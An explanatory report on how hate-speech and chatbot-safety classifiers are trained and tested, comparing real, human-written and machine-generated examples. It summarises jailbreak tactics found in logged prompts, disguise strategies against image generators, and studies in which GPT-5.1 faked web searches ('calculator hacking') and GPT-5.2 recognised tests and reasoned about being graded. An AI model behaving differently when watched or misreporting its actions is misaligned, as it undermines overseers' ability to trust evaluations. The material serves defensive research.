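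The German results are more encouraging for written data. The classifier that Goldzycher and colleagues trained on GAHD, which consists mostly of written examples, had the highest average precision on German tweets, at 19.3%. Perspective scored 18.8%, and the other four German classifiers scored between 1.8% and 8.5%. GAHD may not account for all of the difference, because the training data also included older German datasets and the classifiers differ in other ways. Still, training on written examples didn't prevent the classifier from working comparatively well on real posts.

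HateDay can't show how well the best models of 2026 would detect hate speech. The researchers chose their classifiers in August 2024, and the two language models had only 8 billion parameters each. They asked these models a one-sentence question three times per tweet, without defining hate, and used the share of "hateful" answers as the score. That allows only four possible scores, too few to rank 20,000 tweets well. A current model given the full labelling guidelines might do far better, and anyone could test this because the dataset is public.

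### What HateCheck can show

Röttger and colleagues built HateCheck because ordinary test scores hide specific faults. They reviewed earlier research, interviewed 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate, and wrote 29 tests for the weaknesses they identified. Eighteen tests cover ways of expressing hate, such as threats or misspelled insults, and the other 11 cover harmless sentences that look similar. Most of the cases come from templates filled with the names of seven groups, and the average case is about nine words long.

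A classifier that fails one of these tests has a real fault. The researchers trained two classifiers on well-known Twitter datasets, and both had a macro F1 of about 70 on test data from the same source. Yet they correctly classified only 13% and 12% of the harmless sentences that negate hate, such as "No [group] deserves to die", and Perspective correctly classified 4%. The classifiers had apparently learned to react to certain phrases, which their ordinary test scores barely showed. Similar mistakes occur on real tweets. HateCheck tests whether a classifier flags people who quote hate to condemn it, and the false alarms in HateDay included tweets that mentioned hate.

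Passing these tests is weaker evidence than failing them. SiftNinja, a commercial filter, correctly classified all the neutral and positive statements about groups and 96% of the negated hateful statements, but only because it flagged almost nothing. It caught just 9% of the hateful cases. Overall accuracy can also mislead, by favoring a program that flags too much. A program that flagged every case would be right 69% of the time, compared with 63% and 60% for the researchers' own two classifiers.

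Passing every HateCheck test would show only that a classifier lacks 29 particular weaknesses in short English sentences about seven groups. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend HateCheck as a supplement to tests on real hate speech. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a chatbot model, similarly warns of its own tests that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

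HateCheck also leaves out the hardest material on purpose. Five annotators checked each case, and the researchers removed any case on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label, along with other cases made from the same templates. They also excluded humour, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful. Clear labels make a failure easy to interpret, but the tweets that classifiers missed in HateDay often had no clear label.

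### Prompts from users and from recruited attackers

People use chatbots differently from social media, mostly asking questions and giving instructions. In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied what users typed into a free online demo of Vicuna, an open chatbot, over two weeks in spring 2023. They built a set of 10,166 prompts from a random sample. They first used Perspective to set aside prompts that were almost certainly harmless, and four researchers labelled the rest. Overall, 7.1% of the prompts were toxic, and 1.75% were jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick the chatbot into ignoring its rules.

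The moderation tools of the time missed most of the toxic prompts. At the settings their developers recommended, OpenAI's tool caught 11.7% and Perspective caught 2.7%. Lin and colleagues then trained the same language model on different datasets and tested each version on the logged prompts. The model's F1 was 72.1 when trained on other logged prompts, 51.6 when trained on the best of six older datasets, which contains abuse directed at conversational AI, and 42.7 when trained on all six combined.

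This supports collecting examples from where the classifier will run. It doesn't show that logged prompts are better than written ones, because none of the six datasets consisted of prompts from recruited attackers. Real text from the wrong setting was of little use. One of the weaker datasets contained real online comments, and the model reached an F1 of only 28.4 on it.

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) compares users with recruited attackers more directly. The researchers took prompts from two public logs of chatbot conversations and had GPT-4 list the tactics in each. They counted 6.26 tactics per prompt in the logs and 1.77 in HH-RLHF, the collection in which crowdworkers attacked a chatbot. Two other safety training collections had 1.82 and 2.07. The logs contained 5,688 distinct tactics, while the HH-RLHF sample contained 66.

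The second comparison is unfair to the crowdworkers, because the researchers examined 16,854 logged prompts but only 500 from HH-RLHF, and a larger sample almost always contains more distinct tactics. HH-RLHF was slightly more varied by the share of tactics found that were distinct, at 7.5% compared with 5.4% in the logs, though this measure favours small samples.

Selection also affects the count per prompt. The researchers kept a logged prompt only if OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the conversation and the prompt then drew a harmful reply from a chatbot with light safety training. This removed simple attempts that failed, and the paper describes no such filter for the HH-RLHF sample. The crowdworkers had also faced early chatbots that may not have needed elaborate attacks. Still, the comparison shows that some ordinary users, without being asked, wrote more complicated attacks than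 the training data of the time contained, though it can't show how common such users were.

Newer studies that train on logged prompts don't always test on them. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) trained small safety classifiers on 14 collections, including the logged prompts in ToxicChat. For the final test, they ran 1,400 items from two published benchmarks through four recent chatbots to produce about 43,000 examples. The large number makes the scores more precise, but they still measure performance on benchmark prompts, not on what users type.

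### Replaying real conversations before a release

Chatbot developers have logs that outside researchers lack, and OpenAI has used its logs in published safety tests since 2025. When it released GPT-5 that year, OpenAI reported that its recent models scored almost perfectly on its standard set of requests for forbidden content, so the set no longer showed whether a new model was safer. It introduced a harder set based on real conversations, which OpenAI's report for GPT-5.5 describes as representative of "challenging examples from production data", meaning traffic from real users. This report classifies the harder set as adversarial examples sampled from real content.

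Real conversations chosen for their difficulty may still be a poor guide to ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They drew conversations at random from an existing model's traffic, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers graded the new model's real replies in the same way and compared the rates of misbehaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5.

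The researchers could compare these forecasts with the results of the hard prompts for nine kinds of forbidden content. Across three releases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The random conversations predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the hard prompts in seven (54%), which is close to chance. The gap narrows when smaller changes are included, with the random conversations correct in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16.

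Extremism accounts for half of the hard prompts' six errors:

| Release | Real rate per 100,000 replies | Rate in replayed conversations | Failures on hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 0.1 to 2.0 | 0.7 to 1.3 | 0% to 0% |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 2.0 to 0.8 | 1.9 to 1.3 | 0% to 0% |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 0.8 to 4.6 | 0.8 to 1.3 | 0% to 0% |

No model failed on any of the hard prompts about extremism, so those prompts couldn't show a change. The replayed conversations about extremism showed the right direction of change each time but understated its size. When extremism is excluded, the replayed conversations were right in nine of ten cases and the hard prompts in seven, a much smaller advantage than when it is included.

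Both methods used real conversations, so the study shows the effect of selecting hard cases, not of having people write them. Written prompts are also a selection of hard cases, so they probably have the same problem. Prompts that once made a model fail can be used to test whether later models still fail on them, but those models may have new failures on other prompts.

The forecasts weren't accurate enough to replace measurement after release. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. But they were closer than that assumption for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

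### Failures that nobody had written a test for

Someone has to think of a failure before they can write a test for it. OpenAI wasn't tracking what it calls calculator hacking before it released GPT-5.1, which used its web browser to do arithmetic and behaved as though it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues later found this behavior by having an automated auditor read GPT-5.1's replies to replayed conversations, so the method could have revealed it before the release. This is only one example, and the failure was fairly common. Their forecast of how often GPT-5.4 would do the same was 21 times too low, mainly because the replay didn't fully reproduce the conditions of real use.

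Developers can continue this search after release. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to study how users respond to a chatbot, since a user's reaction can reveal a problem that no test covers.

Models can also recognise tests, and may behave better when they do. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own work came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from every group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real conversations. The conventional tests included exam questions and coding exercises, and their format often showed that they were tests, so a written prompt that looked like an ordinary message might be harder to recognise. But in its reasoning while it worked, the model also considered how someone might be monitoring or grading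 it in 62–76% of the tests for deceptive or cheating behaviour, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. The rates in replayed conversations were close to those in real ones.

### What outsiders can test

Only OpenAI can replay its private traffic, and it also ran this study and graded its own models. Outsiders can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users agreed to share these conversations in return for free access to ChatGPT. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic.

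Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that WildChat conversations brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in real use, although the conversations were at least a year older than the model. WildChat worked much worse for failures that arise when a chatbot uses tools or carries out long tasks. About two thirds of its conversations contain no more than two user messages, and few resemble the work that people now give to AI agents.

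Their study also contains evidence for constructed tests. They had a model judge how 15 chatbots from four companies replied to 10,000 WildChat prompts, then compared the ranking with published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates test conversations automatically. For the 11 chatbots with both scores, the two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs. By contrast, the English hate speech classifier with the highest HateCheck score did worst on real tweets among the three compared earlier. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that the WildChat and Petri scores may both largely measure a chatbot's general quality. If so, constructed tests could be good enough to rank chatbots but not to show how often each one fails.

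Sampling real conversations is also a poor way to find the rarest failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a one in ten chance of appearing in a random sample of a million. If it could cause serious harm, a developer has to write prompts that try to provoke it instead of waiting for it to appear.

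## How to add machine-written examples and combine the sources

Human writers are slow, and the work can upset them. They also tend to repeat themselves and miss harms they don't know about. A language model can write thousands of examples overnight on whatever topics a developer lists. People still have to check the results, because a generated example may not match its label or resemble anything people post.

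Developers use language models as writers in four main ways, and many projects combine several of them.

| Method | What the model receives | Advantage over human writing | Problem that returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in a template | A request with blanks for the topic, narrator and style | Even coverage of the listed topics | Repeated patterns, and gaps where nobody listed a topic |
| Varying a human example | A prompt that a person wrote | Many more examples for the same human work | The habits and blind spots of whoever wrote the originals |
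| Rewriting a real post | A post that someone has labelled | Content that somebody really posted | The shortage of harmful posts, and labels that may no longer fit |
| Imitating real prompts | Samples of real text and a new topic | More natural wording | Invented content |

### OpenAI's templates

In 2022, Markov and colleagues had too few examples of self-harm and graphic violence to train even a first classifier, so they had GPT-3 write some. A program randomly filled in the blanks in their prompt template. One request was for a forum post about cutting, told by a friend of a teenage girl in average writing with some errors, that contained the word "camera" and avoided the phrase "self-harm". The random details make the output more varied, and banning the obvious phrase keeps the classifier from relying on it.

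For categories that were still rare after several rounds of active learning, the researchers showed GPT-3 a few existing harmful examples and asked it to write more. People labelled the new texts and checked that they didn't amplify biases in the originals. The paper reports an improvement but gives no figure for it.

The paper does report the effect of a set of 69,000 "curated" examples. Adding them to about 90,000 public ones raised the area under the precision-recall curve for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. The curated set relied on frames such as "… is selfish", filled with an ethnic group to make a hateful example or with something like a black blanket to make a harmless one. As in a contrast pair, the insult and the word "black" each appeared in both hateful and harmless examples. But people devised these frames, and the paper doesn't report how many of the 69,000 examples GPT-3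 wrote. The gain is therefore better evidence that careful design helps than that machine-written examples do.

OpenAI added 60,000 labelled texts from its customers' traffic and also tried using 100,000 unlabelled ones. It trained the classifier on the public examples while using the unlabelled texts to make it represent public and customer text similarly. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve on a test set from the traffic.

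| Category | Public examples | Public and curated | Public and unlabelled traffic | Public, curated and labelled traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful content | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Hateful threats | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Self-harm | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| Graphic violence | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

The curated examples improved the classifier in seven of the eight categories OpenAI measured, but made it worse at detecting graphic violence. Unlabelled traffic helped more than the curated examples in five of the eight. A developer who already has real traffic should therefore try it before paying for new examples, even if they can't afford to label it.

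Large amounts of unchecked text made the classifier worse. The researchers generated twice as many examples as their labelled training set contained and took each label from the request, so anything GPT-3 wrote when asked for harmful text counted as harmful. They suspect that wrong labels caused the decline. Earlier studies had reported gains from similar data, but most started with only a handful of labelled examples, when even noisy data can help. Current models follow instructions much better than GPT-3 did, so they would probably produce fewer wrong labels.

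### Varying what people wrote

*Adversarial Nibbler*, the public contest for prompts that make image generators produce unsafe pictures, gave researchers human ideas to expand. *From Seed to Harvest* (2025) starts with 1,000 of the contest's prompts, 250 each for bias, hate, sexual content and violence. The researchers identified seven strategies from the contestants' descriptions of their attacks. One was to name something that looks like the forbidden object, such as ketchup for blood.

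Four language models each wrote five variants of every prompt for every strategy. A program then sorted each set of 20 variants into four groups by meaning and kept one from each group. That should have produced 28,000 new prompts, but the models refused some requests, so the final set has 27,650. The work took about 12 hours of computing, while the contest took months.

The new set mentions 535 different places, compared with 58 in the original 1,000 human prompts, but it is nearly 28 times as large. A fairer comparison uses 1,050 prompts that the models wrote from the strategies alone, without a human example. These mention 130 places, more than twice as many as the human prompts. One of the strategies was to vary the place, so this mainly shows that language models can follow that instruction.

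The variants weren't consistently better attacks. When the researchers ran three automatic detectors on the resulting images, the share flagged as unsafe fell from 41% to 31% on one and from 18% to 12% on another, but rose from 15% to 36% on the third. Varying a prompt also doesn't add a new idea of what to attack. The researchers warn that if the original prompts lack variety, the variants may repeat or amplify the originals' biases. They used the prompts to test image generators, so the study can't show whether such variants would train a better text classifier.

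Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple trained a classifier on generated prompts. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) describes a method in which people write the first examples, and a language model then expands the list of topics, puts them into realistic requests and varies the tone. For their experiments, the team used public collections. They fine-tuned a generator on prompts that were hard for a small classifier, after discarding the hardest fifth as probable errors. They then generated 10,000 new examples and trained the classifier further on them.

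The classifier's F1 rose by two to four points on three test sets but fell from 68.6 to 57.2 on ToxicChat, the set of logged user prompts. However, the area under the precision-recall curve on ToxicChat rose from 0.74 to 0.78, which means the classifier had become better at ranking user prompts by harm. The fall in F1 therefore probably came from a threshold that no longer suited the classifier's scores. A developer who looked only at F1 might have discarded useful examples. Developers should choose the threshold again, on real text, whenever they add generated data.

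Ilin and colleagues also tried rewarding the generator for examples that the classifier got wrong. The generator soon learned to produce unsafe text where it should have written safe text, and the reverse, so the classifier's correct answers were counted as mistakes. Examples that human writers mislabel cause the same problem. Some training methods also made the generator repeat itself, much as human writers fall back on templates.

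### Making generated prompts look real

Generated prompts often have correct grammar and similar lengths, and they often state the harmful intent more openly than a real user would. A classifier trained on them may learn to recognise the generator's style instead of the harm.

*HaloGuard 1.0*, released in July 2026, tries to prevent this by having the generator copy the length, tone and vocabulary of an existing prompt each time. In a single response, the generator writes a harmful request and a harmless one on the same topic. A request for help with arson might come with a question about how investigators recognise arson. The researchers also disguise both kinds of prompt in the same ways, such as with role play or unusual formatting, so that the disguise doesn't reveal the label. Because language models tend to write more than they are asked to, the researchers request shorter texts than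 they want.

They used this method to build a set of about 1.26 million prompts in 46 languages. The smaller of their two classifiers averaged an F1 of 90.9 on seven English test sets, compared with 87.0 for the best of the other open classifiers they tested, some of which were much larger. This is strong evidence that a dataset made almost entirely of generated text can train a good classifier of chatbot prompts.

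It is weaker evidence for imitating real prompts, because the researchers didn't train a version without imitated prompts. Many of the prompts they imitated also weren't typed by ordinary users. Of about 161,000 texts in their pools, roughly 10,700 came from two collections of logged user prompts, though some of the other collections may also contain user prompts. Four of the seven test sets come from collections whose training portions supplied prompts to imitate, so the classifier had an advantage on those tests because it had trained on similar text. Its lowest score, 83.5, was on ToxicChat. The researchers built the classifier to detect harmful requests and don't claim that it recognises hateful posts.

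Their work on other languages shows how easily a classifier can learn a false clue from generated data. They first translated only the harmful prompts, and the classifier learned to treat non-Latin scripts as dangerous. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. They then translated harmless prompts as well, which reduced the problem but didn't remove it. In a multilingual test, the smaller classifier wrongly flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indic languages such as Hindi, compared with 22.1% in English.

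In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) imitated the form of the attacks they expected, rather than individual prompts, to train a Polish classifier at the company Billennium. Most of their training texts were statements, but people who attack a chatbot tend to give it orders, such as "write how to" do something illegal. The researchers therefore generated harmful orders, which made up about 5% of the 26,248 training texts. When they removed all the generated text, macro F1 on 520 Polish attack prompts fell from 63.3 to 47.2, the largest drop in ten such experiments.

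The test set doesn't give a reliable measure of that drop. Macro F1 gives each of the five categories the same weight, but only 18 of the 520 prompts have sexual content and only four are vulgar. The researchers also chose the thresholds on the test set itself. Most of the prompts, 505 of them, concern crime. The F1 for crime rose from 67.5 to 98.5 after the researchers added generated crime prompts, but a program that labeled every prompt as crime would also score 98.5.

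A second test is more informative. The researchers used a Polish translation of another benchmark to compare 915 plain prompts with 810 that wrapped the request in role play or fiction. Their classifier's F1 was 1.9 points lower on the wrapped prompts. Sójka, an earlier Polish classifier trained on real texts labelled by volunteers, had an F1 that was 8.7 points lower. The difference between the two drops is just short of conventional statistical significance. The classifiers also differ in other ways, so the generated orders may not be the reason for the smaller drop.

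### When the generator refuses

Górski and colleagues had a more basic problem generating self-harm examples. A commercial service's content filter let through only 14 of their 200 generation requests. Rather than try to get around the filter, they used a program to combine lists of verbs, targets, actions and contexts into 200 prompts. This kept the category in the dataset, but the prompts had the repetition typical of templates.

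Refusals can also unbalance a dataset without anyone noticing. HaloGuard used language models to translate its prompts and typically lost 5–20% of the harmful ones in each language, and more in languages with little training data. In one case, a search for English refusal phrases missed a refusal in Swahili, and the pipeline saved it as an example of a harmless prompt. The pipeline now compares the meaning of each translation with 16 standard refusals in several languages.

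Automatic checks can also reject good examples. The same team had a model check whether each harmful translation kept its original intent. In a trial with Amharic, the model rejected 29 of 30 translations that other checks and a manual review had found accurate. The team turned the check off for Amharic and some other African languages. For languages that a model handles badly, a developer needs speakers to write examples and check the generated ones.

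Some researchers avoid refusals by using "uncensored" models, which their makers have trained to comply with any request. This provides enough examples, but the developer then has to control access to a model that will write harmful instructions for anyone.

### How generated text compares with real hate speech

*On the Impact of Hate Speech Synthetic Data on Model Fairness* (Casula and Tonelli, 2025) is the closest comparison on social media posts. The researchers started with 1,000 real posts from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube and compared ways of adding up to 30,000 new ones. Six language models wrote posts, either after further training on the real ones or after seeing three of them as examples. Sometimes the researchers also told the model which group the post should be about. As an alternative that takes little compute, a program edited the real posts by swapping, inserting or deleting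 words or replacing them with synonyms. The researchers tested the resulting classifiers on other real posts from the same collection.

| Training data | F1 for hate | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 real posts | 65.2 | 77.3 |
| The same posts, repeated to make 31,000 | 65.3 | 77.3 |
| Real posts and word edits | 71.4 | 79.9 |
| Real posts and language model text, 24 versions | 65.2–70.9 | 77.4–80.1 |

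Most of the generated text helped, but none of it clearly beat the word edits, which cost almost nothing to produce. The edits gave the highest F1 for six of the seven kinds of target, including religion and disability. The exception was age, where the best generated set scored 62.0 and the word edits 58.9, but results for that small group varied a lot between runs. For a team with few real posts, random word edits are a sensible first experiment and a minimum standard for judging text generated by a language model.

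The researchers' filter may have made the generated posts less useful. They kept a post only if a classifier trained on the original 1,000 posts assigned it the intended label. This removed many mislabelled posts, but it also removed every correctly labelled post that the classifier got wrong, and those were the adversarial examples by the definition used for training data. The researchers describe no such filter for the word edits. They also used small language models, with at most 8 billion parameters, so a current model with human checks might do better.

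In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) compared real posts with machine rewrites. They took 200 posts from the forum 4chan that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged, and had an uncensored model rewrite each one while keeping its meaning. The tool still flagged 184 of the rewrites. The researchers then gave both versions of those 184 posts to nine chatbots, with nine ordinary tasks such as translating or summarising the text.

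The chatbots responded almost identically to the two versions. GPT-5.2, for instance, produced harmful output on an average of 3.27 of the nine tasks with the real posts and 3.20 with the rewrites. The largest gap for any chatbot was about 0.1 tasks. Rewriting therefore seems to preserve whatever makes a chatbot comply or refuse, at least for openly hateful posts that an automatic tool can recognise.

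A classifier could still treat the two versions very differently. A chatbot may respond to a post's meaning, while a classifier in training can pick up any detail of its wording. Chu and colleagues also left out the 16 rewrites that the tool no longer flagged, which may have changed the most. A developer could test the method by training one classifier on real posts and another on their rewrites, then running both on new real posts. The test would need to include subtle posts, since a small change in wording is more likely to remove an implied insult than an open threat.

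### A procedure for combining the sources

Recent projects differ widely in how much generated text they use. It makes up about 5% of the training data in *Baszta* and nearly all of it in *HaloGuard 1.0*. Singh and colleagues list the sources for their text and image classifier roughly from largest to smallest, and purely generated examples come last. The larger sources include annotator-labelled images, multilingual text, and harmless documents and charts. In the annotated part, 99% of the images are real photographs or text on a plain background, because generated images in older datasets were often blurry. However, a language model wrote the explanations that accompany the labels.

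Neither Singh and colleagues nor the HaloGuard researchers report what happens when they remove one of these sources, so no ratio from these projects is safe to copy. A developer has to find the right mix by testing, which first requires a trustworthy test set.

The first step is to set aside a random sample of real posts, chosen without keywords or classifier scores. Three people label each post, and nobody uses the sample for training, for choosing thresholds or as material for a generator. Posts from a later period than the training data also test the classifier on new slang. The developer should remove any training example that closely matches a reserved post. Górski and colleagues had to drop one Polish benchmark as a test because they had added it as a source and found 899 of its 900 texts in their training data.

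The developer should next look for harmful posts in the remaining real data, using searches, several classifiers and active learning, while still drawing some posts at random. Another 30,000 judgements could yield a set with about 700 hateful posts. The developer should reserve part of this set for choosing thresholds and include plenty of harmless text in that part. When the Polish team used thresholds fitted to their attack prompts, the classifier flagged every harmless text as crime. With new thresholds chosen on a balanced set, it flagged 5.5% of harmless texts, but macro F1 on the attack prompts fell from 70.0 to 49.6. The developer should also weight the examples to match the real prevalence of harmful posts on the platform, since precision depends on it.

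A first classifier trained on the real posts will show where written examples are most useful. If it misses 140 of the 700 hateful posts when tested on posts outside its training data, the developer can read those mistakes and might find 40 sarcastic compliments and 25 insults in slang the classifier doesn't recognize. Writers can produce more of each, along with harmless sentences that look similar. They should also try to fool the classifier in any way they can, because the 140 mistakes include only the kinds of abuse that the search found. Some writers' entries should go only into the test data.

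The next step is to have a language model write variants of the missed posts and the writers' best entries. The same model should write both the harmful and the harmless variants, so that its style doesn't give away the label. People should label at least a sample of the variants without seeing what the developer requested. If many labels differ from the request, the developer should check the whole batch. The developer should also remove refusals and near-duplicates, but keep a variant if people agree on its label and only the classifier disagrees. All the variants of one original should be on the same side of the train-test split, as HaloGuard's are. Otherwise the test partly measures whether the classifier has memorized the original.

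Finally, the developer trains the classifier several times, leaving out one source each time, and scores each version separately on the reserved posts, entries by unseen writers and variants of unseen originals. If the generated examples improve the score on other generated examples but not on the reserved posts, the classifier has probably learned the generator's style, and the developer should use fewer generated examples or make them more realistic. If the annotators' examples improve the score on unseen writers' entries but cause more false alarms on the reserved posts, the training data may need more harmless look-alikes.

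The reserved sample can detect only large differences in how much hate a classifier catches. At a prevalence of 0.7%, 10,000 random posts contain about 70 hateful ones. If the classifier catches 56 of them, its recall is 80%, with a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 70) = 0.094

or about 9 points either way. Suppose a new version catches four hateful posts that the old one missed, and loses none. If the two versions were equally good, four differences would all point the same way one time in eight by chance alone. The sample measures false alarms much more precisely, because it contains about 9,930 harmless posts. If the classifier wrongly flags 5% of them, the margin is only about 0.4 points.

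To bring the margin of error for recall down to 5 points, the developer would need about 250 hateful posts, which means labeling some 35,000 random ones. The developer can build this up gradually by labeling another 10,000 random posts every three months, which will provide about 280 hateful posts after a year, as long as all the labeled posts are kept out of the training data.
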